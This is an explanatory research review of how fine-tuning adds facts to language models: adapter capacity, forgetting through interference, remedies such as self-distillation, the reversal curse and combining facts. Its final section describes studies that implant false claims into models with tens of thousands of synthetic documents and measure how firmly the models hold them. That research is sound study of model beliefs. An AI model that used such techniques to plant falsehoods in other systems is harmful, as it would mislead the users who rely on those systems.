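Thinking Machines Lab had predicted that reinforcement learning would need little storage, because a right-or-wrong reward supplies at most about one bit per answer. Training on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each would then provide at most about 320,000 bits, while even a rank-1 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters. Reinforcement learning can still store answers that the model already produces often. On three-digit addition, reinforcement learning stored about 57 bits specific to its training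 examples and supervised fine-tuning about 193, though both reached about 94 to 95% accuracy. These results come from one small model and two artificial tasks, but they fit the earlier evidence that reinforcement learning helps models retrieve facts already in their weights.

### When an adapter runs out of space

Two widely cited studies seem to disagree about whether adapters learn as well as full fine-tuning. For *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on programming and mathematics. After continued pretraining on 20 billion tokens of code, the fully fine-tuned model solved 26.3% of the problems in a programming test, and the model with the best adapter, of rank 256, solved 22.4%. Full fine-tuning had nearly reached 22.4% after only 4 billion tokens. But Thinking Machines Lab found that adapters learned as efficiently as full fine-tuning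 on typical instruction and reasoning datasets.

The amount of data explains most of the disagreement. When Biderman and colleagues trained on 73 million tokens of programming questions and answers instead, the rank-256 adapter matched full fine-tuning (49.8% against 49.7%), while a rank-16 adapter reached only 35.8% after four passes. Thinking Machines Lab also saw low-rank adapters fall behind as training went on, at a point that depended on their rank. After that point, the adapters kept learning, but more slowly.

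A rank-256 adapter on a 7-billion-parameter model should hold between 1.3 and 2.2 billion bits, using Tan and colleagues' range. Storing a tenth of a bit from each of 20 billion tokens would fill it, so a lack of space is a plausible cause of the gap. Another is that an adapter restricts how training can change each weight matrix. Both studies measured general performance rather than counting new facts, so they do not show how many facts it takes to fill an adapter.

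Adapters that learn less also tend to make the model forget less of what it already knew. After training on the 20 billion tokens of code, the model with the rank-256 adapter averaged 61.7% on three tests of common sense and general knowledge, compared with 54.5% for full fine-tuning. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports less forgetting with adapters even when both methods fit the new task equally well, though adapters can cause more forgetting if training changes them too fast.

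Even the smallest adapter has more than enough room for a few thousand facts. The more likely limits are the number of repetitions needed to teach them and the harm those repetitions do to the rest of the model.

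## Why does learning new facts make a model wrong about old ones, and can this be prevented?

A model that learns new facts through fine-tuning starts to give wrong answers to questions it used to answer correctly. The most likely cause is interference, in which training on the new facts disturbs old facts that the network represents similarly. Several methods prevent most of the damage in models of up to 8 billion parameters, but some do so by keeping the model from learning the new facts at all.

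### How much a model loses

When Gekhman and colleagues trained PaLM 2-S on Unknown questions alone, its accuracy on the whole test set fell from 37.5%, when accuracy on the development set peaked, to 25.8% after 50 epochs. Both figures are low because a third of the test questions were Unknown. Over the same period, accuracy on the HighlyKnown test questions fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. A model trained for as long on HighlyKnown questions still answered 98.4% of the HighlyKnown test questions correctly, so the length of training alone does not cause the loss.

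To relate the damage to what the model had learned, the team recorded test accuracy after every epoch for each mixture of Known and Unknown training questions, and fitted a linear regression:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (Known share fitted) − 8.3 × (Unknown share fitted)

Each share is the number of training questions of that type that the model answers correctly, divided by the size of the whole training set. If a dataset is half Known and half Unknown, and early in training the model has learned 90% of the Known questions and 10% of the Unknown ones, the shares are 0.45 and 0.05, and the predicted accuracy is 36.9 + 3.3 − 0.4 = 39.8%. Once the model has learned everything, both shares are 0.5 and the prediction drops to 36.4%. The measured accuracy for this mixture was 43.0% at the peak and 38.8% at the end, so both predictions are two or three points too low, but the predicted decline is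 roughly the right size. Across all the mixtures, the formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.86).

Models learn Unknown questions late, so the regression can't separate the harm done by those questions from the harm done by long training. The team therefore trained on each mixture with the Unknown questions removed. Accuracy then hardly declined between its peak and epoch 50.

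Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that did not appear in the training data, so learning where obscure places are can evidently make a model wrong about who founded an organisation. The team had set aside seven relations, such as who founded an organisation and which language a work was written in. Accuracy on these fell by up to 6 points, compared with up to 14 on the relations used in training. A regression of the same form on the unseen relations found smaller effects, +3.2 for the Known share and −3.0 for the Unknown share.

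Kaplan and colleagues measured the loss more directly, using HighlyKnown facts that they held out of training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 Known and 8,000 Unknown questions. In the first epoch or two, the model learned the question format and answered 93% of the held-out questions correctly. Its accuracy fell to 78% as it learned the new facts, then levelled off once it had learned nearly all of them. A model trained on the Known questions alone stayed at about 96%. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, ended 11 to 12 points below the same models trained only on Known questions.

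Learning new facts does more damage to facts that a model only partly knows. Accuracy on MaybeKnown questions, which test such facts, fell by about 21 points in the small model and 18 to 19 points in the larger ones.

### Three explanations

Fine-tuning might cause the damage by teaching the model to answer without drawing on what it knows, since every training example rewards it for producing an answer, even when it has no knowledge to base one on. Gekhman and colleagues favour this explanation, partly because the harm spread to unrelated questions. If they are right, unknown facts in the training data should cause similar damage whatever their subject.

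Alternatively, the model may lack the capacity to store more facts, so that new facts displace old ones. If so, forgetting should increase with the number of new facts and affect old facts of every kind.

If interference causes the errors, the similarity between new and old facts should matter more than the number of new facts. For example, if the network represents two towns similarly, a weight change that alters its answer about one town will also alter its answer about the other. Its answers about dissimilar subjects should mostly stay the same.

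The behavioural explanation is incomplete. In these experiments the model answers every question before and after fine-tuning, so a greater tendency to answer can't by itself explain why right answers become wrong. Something must also weaken the connection between a subject and its answer.

### A million invented places

Kaplan and colleagues tested the competing explanations by teaching Qwen2.5-1.5B which country each of many invented places is in. Some names recombined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and the others were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question, countries and training procedure were the same for both kinds of name, and the model learned every new fact in every run.

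Training the model on a million facts about places with realistic names lowered its accuracy on held-out facts about real places by 39 points. When the places had random identifiers instead, accuracy fell by only 0 to 4 points at every scale from a thousand facts to a million. The kind of answer made little difference. When the answers were invented country names or random labels instead of real countries, accuracy still fell by 38 to 41 points with realistic place names and by about 4 points with identifiers.

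The team also made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of each name-like name with pieces of random identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, they measured the cosine similarity between the model's internal representation of each kind of name and its representation of real cities. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. They then taught the model 10,000 facts using each kind of name.

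| New place names | Similarity to real cities | Loss on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The loss rises with similarity, as expected if interference is the cause. The hidden states for the held-out places also moved more when the new names resembled them. In the first epoch, they drifted by about 5% with both identifiers and name-like names, probably because the model was learning the question format. The drift then stopped with identifiers but continued to about 11% with name-like names.

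A lack of storage capacity does not easily explain these results. Specifying one of about 200 countries takes less than 8 bits, so a million such facts contain under 8 million bits, well below 1% of what 1.5 billion parameters can hold at 2 bits each. Pretraining may have left little of that capacity free, but in that case learning the identifiers should also have displaced old facts.

Limited capacity does contribute to forgetting in very small models that have trained for a long time. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained a 6-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, or about 17,000 per parameter. When they fine-tuned it on Spanish, it could improve only by getting worse at English, even with a method that otherwise prevents forgetting. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The experiment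 tested whole languages, so it doesn't show how many individual facts would cause the same problem in a larger model.

The identifiers also count against the behavioural explanation, since the base model knows no more about Loc_fcfb46ee than about Bergadena and training rewards it for answering in both cases. However, the model might learn to guess only when a question contains something like a random identifier, and treat ordinary names as before. This narrower version of the explanation is hard to distinguish from interference, because under both, training on one subject affects others in proportion to their resemblance.

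### A simple model of interference

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with an associative memory, a mathematical object that stores pairs of vectors. Each subject x has a vector k_x, called its key, and each answer y has a vector u_y. The memory is a matrix W, the sum of u_y k_xᵀ over all stored facts. To answer a question about x, the model gives every possible answer y the score

s_y(x) = u_yᵀ W k_x

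and picks the highest. Suppose that every vector has length 1 and that different vectors are at right angles. Then W multiplied by the key for Milan gives exactly the vector for Italy, so Italy scores 1 and every other country scores 0.

Now the model trains on the new fact that Bergadena is in Greece. One step of gradient descent on the usual loss, with learning rate η, changes the memory by

ΔW = η (u_Greece − ū) k_Bergadenaᵀ

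where ū is the average of all the answer vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them for Bergadena. The step therefore adds some of "Greece" to the memory and subtracts some of whatever the model was predicting. The effect on the score of answer y for Milan is

u_yᵀ ΔW k_Milan = η × [u_y · (u_Greece − ū)] × [k_Bergadena · k_Milan]

The first bracket depends only on the answers, and the second is the overlap between the two keys. If the keys are at right angles, the overlap is zero and Milan is unaffected. If the overlap is 0.7 and η is 0.1, Greece's score for Milan rises by about 0.07 relative to Italy's, provided the model initially gives both countries a low probability for Bergadena. Learning about fifteen such places, all in Greece, would overturn Italy's lead of 1. At an overlap of 0.1, it would take about a hundred.

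In the experiment, the new places were spread evenly over many countries, so most of these pushes cancel and leave a random disturbance. This disturbance grows with ρ√M, where M is the number of new facts and ρ is their typical overlap. The model still recalls an old fact if the correct answer's original lead over the next-best answer is larger than the disturbance, which would explain why half-known facts are forgotten first.

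The theory gets the order of the four kinds of name right, but the measured similarities can't be used directly in its formula. A million identifiers with a similarity of 0.45 would give ρ√M = 450, whereas 10,000 name-like places at 0.71 would give 71. The identifiers should therefore have done far more harm, but they did less than half as much. For the theory to hold, the identifiers' effective overlap must be less than a tenth of that of the name-like places. This is possible if much of the 0.45 comes from a component common to everything the model represents, which would not favour any particular answer when the new answers are varied. Kaplan and colleagues present the theory as qualitative. It also assumes that keys stay fixed during training and that no two new facts have the same answer, neither of which was true in their experiments.

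### Why unrelated questions suffer too

The tests with invented places all used one relation, from a place to its country, so they do not directly explain why PaLM 2-S got worse at naming founders after learning other kinds of fact. In the associative memory, that could happen only if the network's representations of questions about founders and questions about the other facts had something in common.

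Dang and colleagues found that the wording of the question provides some of that common ground. Their invented people each had four attributes: birth year, death year, subject studied and university. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on a set of questions in which every question about one attribute involved a person new to the model, and all other questions involved people it knew. The comparison model trained only on questions about people it knew.

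For people left out of fine-tuning, accuracy on the affected attribute was 26 to 33 points lower than in the comparison model, a loss of more than half. Accuracy on the other three attributes was 1.5 points lower on average. Accuracy on real questions from EntityQuestions, unrelated to the invented people, fell from 19.9% to an average of 16.4%. Some of the large drop may reflect a lack of training examples rather than damage, because the comparison model was fine-tuned on examples of the affected attribute for people whose facts it had already learned. When the team kept some of those examples in training, accuracy declined slowly until new people made up most of the data.

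In a further experiment, the damage depended more on a question's wording than on its meaning. The team trained models on reasoning questions about new people, such as "Is the number of Hakam Cheng's birth year an odd number?", and tested them on variants about people the models knew. Accuracy on the original task fell by 25.6%. On variants with similar wording, it fell by 18.8% when the meaning was the same and by 16.6% when it was different, for instance with "even" in place of "odd". On variants with different wording, it fell by 6.7% when the meaning was the same and by 5.9% when it was different.

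This could account for some of the spread in PaLM 2-S. All of its training questions began with "Answer the following question", and many shared words such as "where" and "who" with the questions on unseen relations. Overlap between whole prompts may therefore matter, not just overlap between the names in them.

Dang and colleagues also found that after training on new facts, the model gave less attention to the person's name when it produced an answer, and accuracy fell along with attention. This would fill the gap in the behavioural explanation, because a model that makes less use of the name will tend to give an answer typical of the question. Adding a penalty for changes in the output of the attention layers reduced the damage considerably. But under this penalty, accuracy on the EntityQuestions test improved even though attention to the names there fell further, so reduced attention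 to the name can't fully explain the loss of accuracy.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, offer a mechanism that could affect every fact at once. They also use an associative memory, but give all keys a common component:

k_i = √α μ + √(1 − α) e_i

Here μ is the same for every fact, e_i is specific to fact i, and α sets how much the keys have in common. Since the specific parts of different keys are nearly at right angles, any two keys overlap by about α, however unrelated their subjects. The effects of the new answers on an old fact mostly cancel if those answers are varied, but if they are concentrated in one part of the vocabulary, training pushes all the old representations in the same direction, towards the new answers.

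In a transformer trained on invented biographies, a common shift in the hidden states caused recall of old facts to collapse when their answers were unlike the new ones. Recall partly recovered as training continued on the new facts alone, then slowly and permanently declined. The recovery shows that the old facts were still in the weights during the collapse. Palit and colleagues trace the collapse to normalisation, a step that keeps the hidden states at a fixed size. As the common shift grows, the part of each state that identifies a particular fact shrinks. This eventually interferes with the new facts too, so training reverses the shift. Subtracting the shift from the hidden states eliminated the collapse, and in a pretrained language model, removing a single direction from each weight update restored old facts.

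A common shift might explain why, in the experiments on packing knowledge into LoRA, the adapter trained on only ten facts answered "Alençon" thousands of times. It explains the PaLM 2-S results less well, because the drops in accuracy on unrelated relations came mostly late in training, as the model learned its Unknown questions. They look more like a gradual decline than an early collapse. Outsiders cannot check this because PaLM 2-S's weights are not public.

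If some facts that seem lost are only hidden, the drop in accuracy after fine-tuning overstates how much knowledge the model has lost. Gekhman and colleagues did not try to separate hidden facts from lost ones.

### Keeping the new facts out

The simplest remedy is to stop training when accuracy on the development set peaks. Even when every training question was Unknown, PaLM 2-S still answered 95.6% of the HighlyKnown test questions correctly at that point. The model has learned few of the new facts by then, so early stopping suits developers who want to teach a format or style rather than new facts. It is harder to apply when a dataset covers many tasks, because each may peak at a different time.

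Developers can also remove the Unknown examples before training. With early stopping, this made almost no difference to PaLM 2-S, but with long training it prevented most of the decline. But to find the Unknown examples, Gekhman and colleagues had to generate more than 15 million answers, and their method works only for questions with short answers. Training only on well-known facts may also hurt recall of obscure ones. In Kaplan and colleagues' small model, accuracy on WeaklyKnown questions fell from about 16% to 5% when the training data were all HighlyKnown, but stayed near 14% when the data included Unknown facts.

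A third option is to freeze the feed-forward layers and train only the attention layers. When the small model was trained this way, it kept its held-out accuracy at 93% and still learned the question format, but it learned only 1% of the new facts. Training only the feed-forward layers gave almost the same results as training the whole model. The model learned 94% of the new facts, and its held-out accuracy fell to 78%. Zucchet and colleagues likewise found that training on new individuals quickly corrupts the associations stored in feed-forward layers.

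But in the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, Kaplan and colleagues report that freezing everything except the attention layers was not enough, and they had to train only one matrix in each attention layer. In the small model, whichever parts they trained, held-out accuracy was lower the more new facts the model learned, so freezing seems to protect old knowledge only to the extent that it keeps the model from learning new facts.

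### Teaching a model to decline

Gekhman and colleagues also kept the Unknown questions but changed their answers to "I don't know". When development-set performance peaked, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. After 50 epochs it answered 55.6%, and its accuracy on those was still 61.8%, so the usual decline did not appear.

The improvement comes with fewer correct answers. Multiplying the two percentages shows that the model answered 36% of all test questions correctly at the peak, compared with 43% for the model trained on the original answers. But it answered only 22% of the questions incorrectly, instead of 57%. Whether this is a better result overall depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

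Ordinary training data rarely consist of isolated questions, and a long answer may mix facts the model knows with facts it doesn't. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) rewrote such answers to match the model's knowledge. Their software splits each answer into claims and writes five questions to test each factual claim. The base model answers each question twice. A claim stays if the model's answers support it on at least two questions and contradict it on no more than two. Another language model then rewrites the answer without the rejected claims, or turns it into a refusal if too little remains.

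They applied this to 3,468 conversations and fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B on them. In two tests, the model then had to write about 500 people and 500 other subjects. The "hallucinations" here are mostly guesses about things the model never knew, rather than errors about facts it has forgotten. The table's counts of false claims are calculated from the reported shares, and "false" means the evidence used for checking did not support the claim.

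| Test and training data | Refusals | True claims | False claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, original answers | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 36.0% |
| People, rewritten answers | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 56.2% |
| Other subjects, original answers | 2 | 8,059 | about 2,500 | 76.6% |
| Other subjects, rewritten answers | 55 | 6,157 | about 1,200 | 84.2% |

On the biographies, the rewriting eliminated over three quarters of the false claims but also half of the true ones. Most refusals were about subjects on which the ordinary model had made things up, though the model sometimes refused to discuss well-known subjects. It also refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for creative writing. Its average score on tests of coding, mathematics and other general abilities fell only from 69.8 to 68.9.

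An existing method deletes claims to which the base model gives a low probability. On the biographies, it raised the share of true claims by less, to 45.1%, but left their number nearly unchanged, at 5,043. It also takes much less computation, because it doesn't involve querying the model about every claim.

Becker and colleagues then varied the proportion of factual claims in the training answers that the model already knew. When it knew all of them, 51.8% of its claims about people were true, compared with 39.5% when it knew half and 39.1% when it knew none. A half-unknown dataset therefore did about as much harm as a wholly unknown one, so the linear relationship in PaLM 2-S does not seem to hold for longer answers. All three datasets contained the same 302 refusals, yet the models trained on them refused 214, 13 and 4 of the biography requests respectively. Examples of refusal apparently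 have little effect if the other training answers go beyond what the model knows. The number of claims per answer also differed between the datasets, from 16.5 with all claims known to 12.6 with none known, which may explain part of the result.

### Learning new facts without losing old ones

Self-distillation is the most successful remedy that still lets the model learn. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the small model for one epoch on Known questions, so that it learned the format, and saved a frozen copy. They then continued training on Known and Unknown questions together, using a loss with two parts:

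loss = loss on the correct answers + λ × divergence from the frozen copy

The divergence, which is weighted by λ, measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from the copy's. For Bergadena, the copy might divide its probability between Italy, Spain and several other countries. Training has to raise the probability of Greece, but the penalty discourages unnecessary changes to the rest of the distribution.

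The table compares this with other methods, all trained on the same 8,000 Known and 8,000 Unknown facts, except for the last row.

| Method | New facts learned | Held-out facts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Penalty on all weight changes | 94.9% | 80.9% |
| Penalty on changes to important weights | 94.8% | 82.6% |
| LoRA adapter, rank 64 | 94.8% | 83.4% |
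| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Known facts only | none | 95.8% |

Self-distillation cut the drop in accuracy on old facts from 15 points to about 2, measured from the 93% peak, and the model learned almost as many new facts as without it. Fine-tuning can therefore add new knowledge with little harm to old knowledge. The method requires a second copy of the model during training, and a larger λ protects old facts better but makes new ones slower to learn.

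Penalties on the weights prevent less forgetting than self-distillation does, and the associative memory suggests why. These penalties limit the size of a change regardless of which old facts it affects. Interference appears in the scores of competing answers, which self-distillation constrains directly. A further test supports this explanation. The team applied the divergence penalty to only the 76 tokens to which the frozen copy gave the highest probability at each position, out of a vocabulary of about 150,000. In a run with 10,000 name-like places, the loss was about 3 points. When the team chose the 76 tokens at random, the loss was about 10 points, the same as with ordinary fine-tuning.

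*MixSD* (2026), which proposes another form of self-distillation, starts from the hypothesis that forgetting depends on how improbable the training answers are under the original model. Improbability can't be the whole explanation, because random labels in place of country names must be very improbable answers, but they caused a drop of only 4 points when the places also had random identifiers.

Marek and colleagues apply the same kind of penalty to text unrelated to the new material. They have the original model generate this text from only a start-of-document marker, then penalise the fine-tuned model for changing its predictions on it. The generated text stands in for the original pretraining data, which most developers of open-weight models do not publish. When they taught a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, the penalty almost entirely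 prevented losses on three tests of science and general knowledge. In a separate experiment on mathematical text, a LoRA adapter learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more, so adapters are not a reliable substitute.

Dang and colleagues use a simpler method, finishing training with questions the model can already answer. When these made up the last 20% of the training data, accuracy on old facts came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Mixing the same questions in throughout training worked less well. The benefit extended to attributes missing from the final questions, so rehearsing the right kind of fact doesn't fully explain it. These results cover only old facts, and ending with familiar material could also weaken some of the new ones.

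Most of these experiments use short questions with one-word answers. Kaplan and colleagues ran a more realistic test with 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and responses in which facts appear only incidentally. Accuracy on held-out facts fell from its peak by 7.4 points with ordinary fine-tuning, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training. The test had only 229 questions, so the last two methods differ by about two questions. However, attention-only training improved the model's responses less than the other two methods did. A judge model preferred its responses to the reference responses 47.2% of the time, compared with 52.3% for self-distillation, 50.5% for ordinary fine-tuning and 38.8% for the base model.

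## Can a model use the facts it has been fine-tuned on?

A model can learn a new fact, keep its old ones, and still fail most questions that depend on the new fact. Fine-tuned models can usually answer reworded questions correctly if the training text was varied. Reversing a fact or combining it with another is much harder. Reasoning before answering helps a lot with combining facts and much less with reversing them.

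Suppose a model has trained on two invented sentences, "Oriel Tamsgard was born in Aarhus" and "Ilse Varn's teacher is Oriel Tamsgard". The table shows five ways to test the first fact. Only the test that combines facts needs the second sentence.

| Use of the fact | Test | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the sentence | Oriel Tamsgard was born in ... | Aarhus |
| Answer a reworded question | Which city does Tamsgard come from? | Aarhus |
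| Reverse the relation | Which cellist comes from Aarhus? | Oriel Tamsgard |
| Combine two facts | Where was Ilse Varn's teacher born? | Aarhus |
| Draw a consequence | Which language did Tamsgard probably speak at school? | Danish |

### Why varied wording matters

Before they measured storage capacity, Allen-Zhu and Li studied the difference between repeating a text and answering questions about it. They trained small models from scratch on six-sentence biographies of 100,000 invented people, which gave details such as birthplace, university and employer. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. The models had therefore trained on the biographies of everyone in the test, but not on questions about them.

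| Biographies of each person | Test questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One, with a fixed sentence order | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, same sentence order | 41% |
| One wording, five random sentence orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

When trained on a single biography per person, the models could recite the text almost perfectly but could not answer questions about it. A larger model and 1,350 passes through the data did not help. The one partial exception was birth dates, which always came straight after the person's name. The models answered 33% of those questions correctly.

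To find the cause, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict each attribute from the model's hidden states at different points in the biography. When the model had been trained on one biography per person, a classifier could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer appeared. The model had linked the employer to all the preceding text, including the birth date and the university, but a question supplies only the person's name. When the model had been trained on five shuffled versions of each biography, the classifiers could predict all six attributes as soon as the name appeared.

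These models were trained on no other text, so the result is probably more extreme than it would be for a model trained on much of the web. Including several differently worded biographies for some people also raised accuracy on people who had only one. Mixing the questions into the same training run as the biographies, instead of adding them afterwards, raised accuracy to 86.6% even with one biography per person. Models with ordinary pretraining can sometimes use a fact after training on only one phrasing of it, as the OpenAI models in *FineTuneBench* did on many questions.

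The wording of a question now seems to matter little for facts learned in pretraining. Calderon and colleagues compared questions that stayed close to the Wikipedia text with more natural versions and found no significant difference in any of 13 models.

### The reversal curse

Paraphrases do not help a model reverse a fact if they all keep the same order. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) invented celebrities, each with a unique description, such as Uriah Hawthorne, the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. For 30 of them, the training sentences always put the name first, and for another 30 they always put the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases. A further group appeared in both orders, to show the model that facts can be reversed. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on these sentences and tested it with new wordings.

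| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is low partly because the model had to reproduce a whole description exactly. That requirement doesn't explain the zeros as well, because GPT-3, when given a description, assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random name from the training data. This was true at every size from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. When the sentence was in the prompt, models could reverse it easily.

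The associative memory used earlier to explain interference may also explain why this happens. Training on Tamsgard's birthplace adds the term u_Aarhus k_Tamsgardᵀ to the memory, so the key for Tamsgard now retrieves Aarhus. A question that starts from Aarhus uses the key for Aarhus. If that key is nearly at right angles to Tamsgard's, the new term contributes almost nothing to the answer. Berglund and colleagues give a similar explanation in terms of gradients, in which a training step rewards the model for predicting the second item from the first but doesn't require it to store the reverse link.

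They also looked for the effect in facts from pretraining. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parents it had named, it identified the celebrity child only 33% of the time. Newer models do better on a different set of facts. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse, and reasoning cut the gap from 9 points to 2. But well-known facts often appear on the web in both orders, so these figures don't show that newer models can reverse a fact they have seen in only one order.

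Calderon and colleagues infer from their multiple-choice tests that models associate the two items in both directions. But when the answer options are names, a model can work in the direction it learned, by starting from each name and recalling what it knows about that person.

One remedy is to train on both directions. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and greatly improved their performance on reversals. A small experiment in *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) suggests that a model may not need to see the reverse of every fact. Qwen2.5-1.5B memorised 100 facts about mothers and their children, and was then trained on the reversed form of 50 of them. It could then reverse some of the other 50, and did better the more thoroughly it had memorised them. The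 experiment covered only one relation, so it is unclear how far the result generalises.

### Learning from training and reading from the prompt

Many of these failures disappear when the facts are in the prompt. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry et al., 2025) measured the difference by giving Gemini 1.5 Flash the same material either as fine-tuning data or in the prompt.

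In Berglund's celebrity test, the model was nearly always right with the data in the prompt and nearly always wrong after fine-tuning on it. Each description had four possible names, so guessing would have scored 25%. The fine-tuned model did worse because it preferred names that had appeared as answers in training, whatever the question. Its near-zero score therefore reflects this bias as well as a failure to reverse the facts.

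The team also built a hierarchy of 110 categories modelled on real animals and objects. They replaced the real words with nonsense ones, such as "gruds" for dogs and "abmes" for mammals, so the model could not rely on what it already knew. After training on short articles about the hierarchy, the model had to answer reworded questions, reverse statements and draw inferences, such as concluding that gruds are warm-blooded because gruds are abmes and abmes are warm-blooded. Putting the text in the prompt worked better overall than training on it, with the largest advantage on reversals and inferences. When the only fact in training about a category was the larger category it belonged to, the model did poorly at working out other facts about it by either method.

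Fine-tuning did produce some correct reversals in this hierarchy. Related statements probably helped, since learning that eagles have wings gives a model another way to connect eagles with birds. A model may therefore use a fact more easily when its training data also contain other facts about the same subject.

Lampinen and colleagues closed most of the gap by having a model write rewordings, reversals and inferences from the training data, then adding these to the fine-tuning set. The fine-tuned model then often did better than a model given the training data in its prompt. However, this means the model is partly trained on what it is tested on, and someone has to anticipate which inferences will matter. The experiments used only one model.

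### Combining facts, with and without reasoning

Models are especially bad at combining two fine-tuned facts in a single step. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that after fine-tuning, four models, including GPT-4o, recalled individual invented facts perfectly but did no better than chance when they had to combine two facts without writing anything down first. They did well when they could write out the intermediate step, which for the question about Ilse Varn would be her teacher's name.

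In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) trained a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to reason in this way about facts from its weights. They first fine-tuned it on the facts, then used worked examples and reinforcement learning to teach it to recall relevant facts before answering. On some inferences that combine two facts, it did about as well as a model with the whole dataset in its prompt. The skill also carried over to a second set of facts that was not used in the reasoning training. Adding written-out inferences to the training data, as in the 2025 study, did not help with facts that had no written-out inferences.

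Reversal remained difficult even with reasoning. This time the team had also trained the model to produce every celebrity's name, so the difficulty could not be due only to a bias against names it had never given as answers. Ordinary fine-tuning still failed, even with 16 attempts per question. The reasoning model sometimes succeeded by guessing names and checking them, which avoids reversing a fact because each check goes from name to description. When asked which free-diver swam with the Kraken, it recalled Cassidy Hammond and rejected her because she was an architect, then rejected a hoverboard racer, a novelist and many others.

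This strategy depends on the model coming up with the right name and recalling its description correctly. The experiment used only 120 names, and a model looking for one person among millions would need some other way to narrow the search. Reasoning at answer time has therefore made the 2024 failure to combine facts much less serious, but a fact learned in only one direction is still hard to retrieve in the other.

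### How deeply a model holds an implanted claim

A model might repeat a claim, and even use it in calculations, but abandon it when challenged. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested this with 24 false claims, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.3 70B on each claim. The training text mixed ordinary web text with 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the claim as true.

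Besides asking about the temperature, the researchers had the model write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. They also told it that it had been trained on something false, asked it to find errors in a text that contained the claim, and had another model argue against the claim. The results depended on how plausible the claim was to begin with.

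| Kind of claim | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Took hold; internally indistinguishable from true statements |
| Earlier event, plausible but false | Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 | Took hold; three of five internally indistinguishable |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Mostly withstood challenge; internally distinguishable |
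| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often failed under challenge |

The internal test checked a smaller model's hidden states for any linear pattern that separated implanted falsehoods from true statements. Such a pattern does not necessarily mean that the model disbelieves the falsehoods, because synthetic documents differ from ordinary text in other ways.

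The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text. Longer reasoning generally did not lead models to reject the claims they had been trained on. In a test of six such claims on Qwen3-32B, it made almost no difference, and the model rarely reversed its position partway through.

Events that happened after the training data ended are closest to the new facts discussed so far, because the model has nothing to unlearn. They are also the weakest evidence that training changed the model's beliefs. The real events were often surprising, so the false versions in which they never happened seemed likely to the model even before training.

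Implanting a claim this way takes far more text than teaching a short answer. The claims usually began to take hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. Without precautions such as mixing in web text, the models also brought up their implanted claim in answers to barely related questions. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found that training Qwen3-8B on documents about a false claim made it worse at distinguishing real things from invented ones, although its scores on three general benchmarks hardly changed.

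To avoid training a new model for every claim, Sutradhar and Roger trained a single model on documents about thousands of false claims, with each document preceded by a statement of its claim in the prompt. When they put a new claim in the prompt, the model treated it as true without mentioning where it came from in 86% of answers to simple questions, compared with 9% before training. But models trained on documents about one claim still defended it better when a user objected. A claim therefore seems to persist somewhat better when it is trained into the weights, even though models can reason more easily from text in the prompt.

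### What a fair test contains

A model can score highly on its training questions by linking each question to its answer, without connecting the answer to anything else it knows. Slocum and colleagues found that direct questions can miss this problem even when the model hasn't seen them before. They kept the number of training documents at 40,000 but varied how many different instructions they used to generate the documents. Using more instructions made little difference to how the model did on direct questions about the claim in the documents, but greatly improved its use of the claim in related tasks and estimates.

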